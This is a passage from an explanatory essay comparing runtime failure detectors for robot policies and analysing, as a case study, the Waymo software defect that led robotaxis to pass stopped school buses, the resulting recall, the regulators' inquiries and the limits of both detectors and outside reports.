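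The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If someone dims the lights, successful runs may all score higher, and any number of them could set off the alarm. *Foresight* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the calibration runs match the conditions of use. For SAFE, the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, so the guarantee didn't formally apply to the tests that mattered most. They also used the same familiar-task rollouts to choose the detector's settings, although the proof assumes that the scoring method is fixed beforehand.

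### Detectors from 2026

Several newer detectors address these weaknesses. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on detectors that use activations and adds deliberately altered situations to both training and calibration, so that a shift in conditions is less likely to make the threshold unreliable. This can help with the kinds of change the builders thought to include.

For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for instance by missing the object or getting stuck. They could then check whether the alarm was right at each moment, rather than over the whole run. But they still set the alarm threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks.

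*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the two main ideas and needs no recorded failures. It measures how far the last layer's activations lie from their usual range and how well successive predictions agree. It avoids STAC's delay by comparing only actions that the policy has already generated. Foresight instead uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action. It therefore suits a robot whose activations are inaccessible, but the world model is slow and hard to run on the robot.

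### Two intentions at a school bus

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Waymo intended its cars to stop and stay stopped, and also to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses.

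These two intentions conflicted, as Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A car would stop or slow for a school bus. Its software would then calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

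According to Waymo, the features for keeping out of the way had existed for some time, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat its own car as being in the way when the car should have waited. As with the Didabots, which stopped building heaps when researchers moved their sensors, a change in one part of the system altered what an older part did.

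### Who noticed

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. A media report about the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA had only this one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought earlier incidents were likely.

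ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo first said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. On that account, the car failed to detect the signals, whereas the recall report describes a car that yields to the bus and then leaves too early. The Atlanta car may have had both problems. Its angle of approach could explain why it began the manoeuvre, but hardly why it continued past the stop arm on the other side.

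In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the school district reported them to the police (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The district's lawyer listed 19 in a letter. In one, the car drove past "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and a spokesman said Waymo refused.

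Waymo's monitoring had also recorded an event on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo didn't name the city in its filing. The company only later recognised this event as the first known case of the defect. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo didn't state in the filing whether the reports from Atlanta and Austin prompted that analysis.

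Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The installation finished 56 days after the first known event, and the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the company's announcement of a voluntary recall on 5 December, and Waymo filed it five days later for 3,067 vehicles. Nobody had to bring in a car, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. But the filing put on the public record a description of the defect and a completion date that NHTSA could check later incidents against.

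### What happened after the update

The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November. This is weak evidence against the fix, because the update was still being installed and some of those cars may have been running the old software. Later cases are stronger evidence. Austin reported its 20th citation on 1 December and had counted 23 violations by late January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the number since the update at four or more.

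In one of these incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin while other drivers went past. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The bus's cameras recorded six vehicles passing, five of them with human drivers. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

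The January case doesn't fit the defect in the recall, because the car sent a query about the bus's signals and moved only after receiving the wrong answer. Other signs also suggest that the recall dealt with one cause among several. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from before 15 November, although Austin alone had counted 20 by 1 December. The engineers had been investigating "increased rates" of passing, which implies that some cars had passed stopped buses before the August release too. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help cars recognise signals, but would do little to prevent a car from leaving after it has recognised them.

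On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

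The defect was widespread for only about two months, and the period after the fix is much longer, so a majority of incidents after the fix doesn't mean that the cars got worse. Most of the violations that Austin counted up to January came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without that total and the number of buses the cars met.

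Waymo's figure has problems too. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. The company's safety chief also said that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. The totals can't be compared, though, because people drive far more there than Waymo's cars do.

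By the end of November 2026, NHTSA had not announced a result. Waymo had meanwhile recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two other problems: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Whether a learned component was at fault

The public record doesn't show that a learned component caused the violations. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed them to "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Developers of driverless cars often train networks to make such predictions, and a retrained network would explain why the problem began with one release. But an engineer could also have changed a written rule, or how predictions reach the rest of the software.

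It is equally unclear how the system decided to drive on. Waymo wrote that it "reasoned that it should proceed", which could describe a hand-written list of priorities or a policy learned from examples. The fix stops the software from ranking "keep out of the way" above "wait for the school bus". Training could produce that change, although it sounds like an edit to a written list.

Waymo could settle this by replaying the recorded scenes with the old prediction method and then the new one, changing nothing else. If the car waits with the old method and leaves with the new one, the new predictions caused it to leave. The company would still have to say whether training had produced them.

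The January incident doesn't show a fault in a learned component either. Recognising a bus's lights in camera images very probably depends on a trained network, and the question suggests that the software was uncertain. But the vehicle stopped and requested help, and it drove past the bus because of a person's mistake.

### What an alarm would have needed

An alarm like SAFE needs rollouts already labelled as failures, so it depends on how failure was defined. A detector trained on labels from the simulator that counted a rollout as a success when the arm opened both the requested drawer and another one would learn to treat that behaviour as fine. Alarms like STAC need no labelled failures, but their designers still decide in advance that a sudden change of plan is suspicious. That would be a poor choice at a school bus, because a waiting car is right to change its plan and drive off each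 time the bus pulls in its stop arm.

The school district could identify failures from bus camera footage without the car's logs or any theory about their cause, because the definition of failure came from outside the company. Under Texas law, passing a school bus's extended stop arm is a violation whatever the car's software calculated.

Outside reports are also more likely to reveal rare failures, because they cover far more driving than a test can. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose a car wrongly drives on once in 1,000 encounters. A test with 300 encounters would miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). A fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would produce about two violations a week.

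The drawback is that each of these discoveries happened near real children. None of the school-bus cases that Waymo reported in its recall involved a collision, but a company can't count on that. Outside reports are also uneven, since a district without cameras on its buses would have had much less to report. And a video can't show which part of the software went wrong, so Waymo needed its own records for that.

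The two methods can support each other. Once a school district has shown what the failure looks like, engineers can search old recordings for more examples, add the situation to their tests, and train an alarm on it. The robot also needs a safe way to respond to the alarm. SAFE assumes that the robot will stop or a person will take over. The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped when it asked for help, and it would have stayed within the law if nobody had answered.
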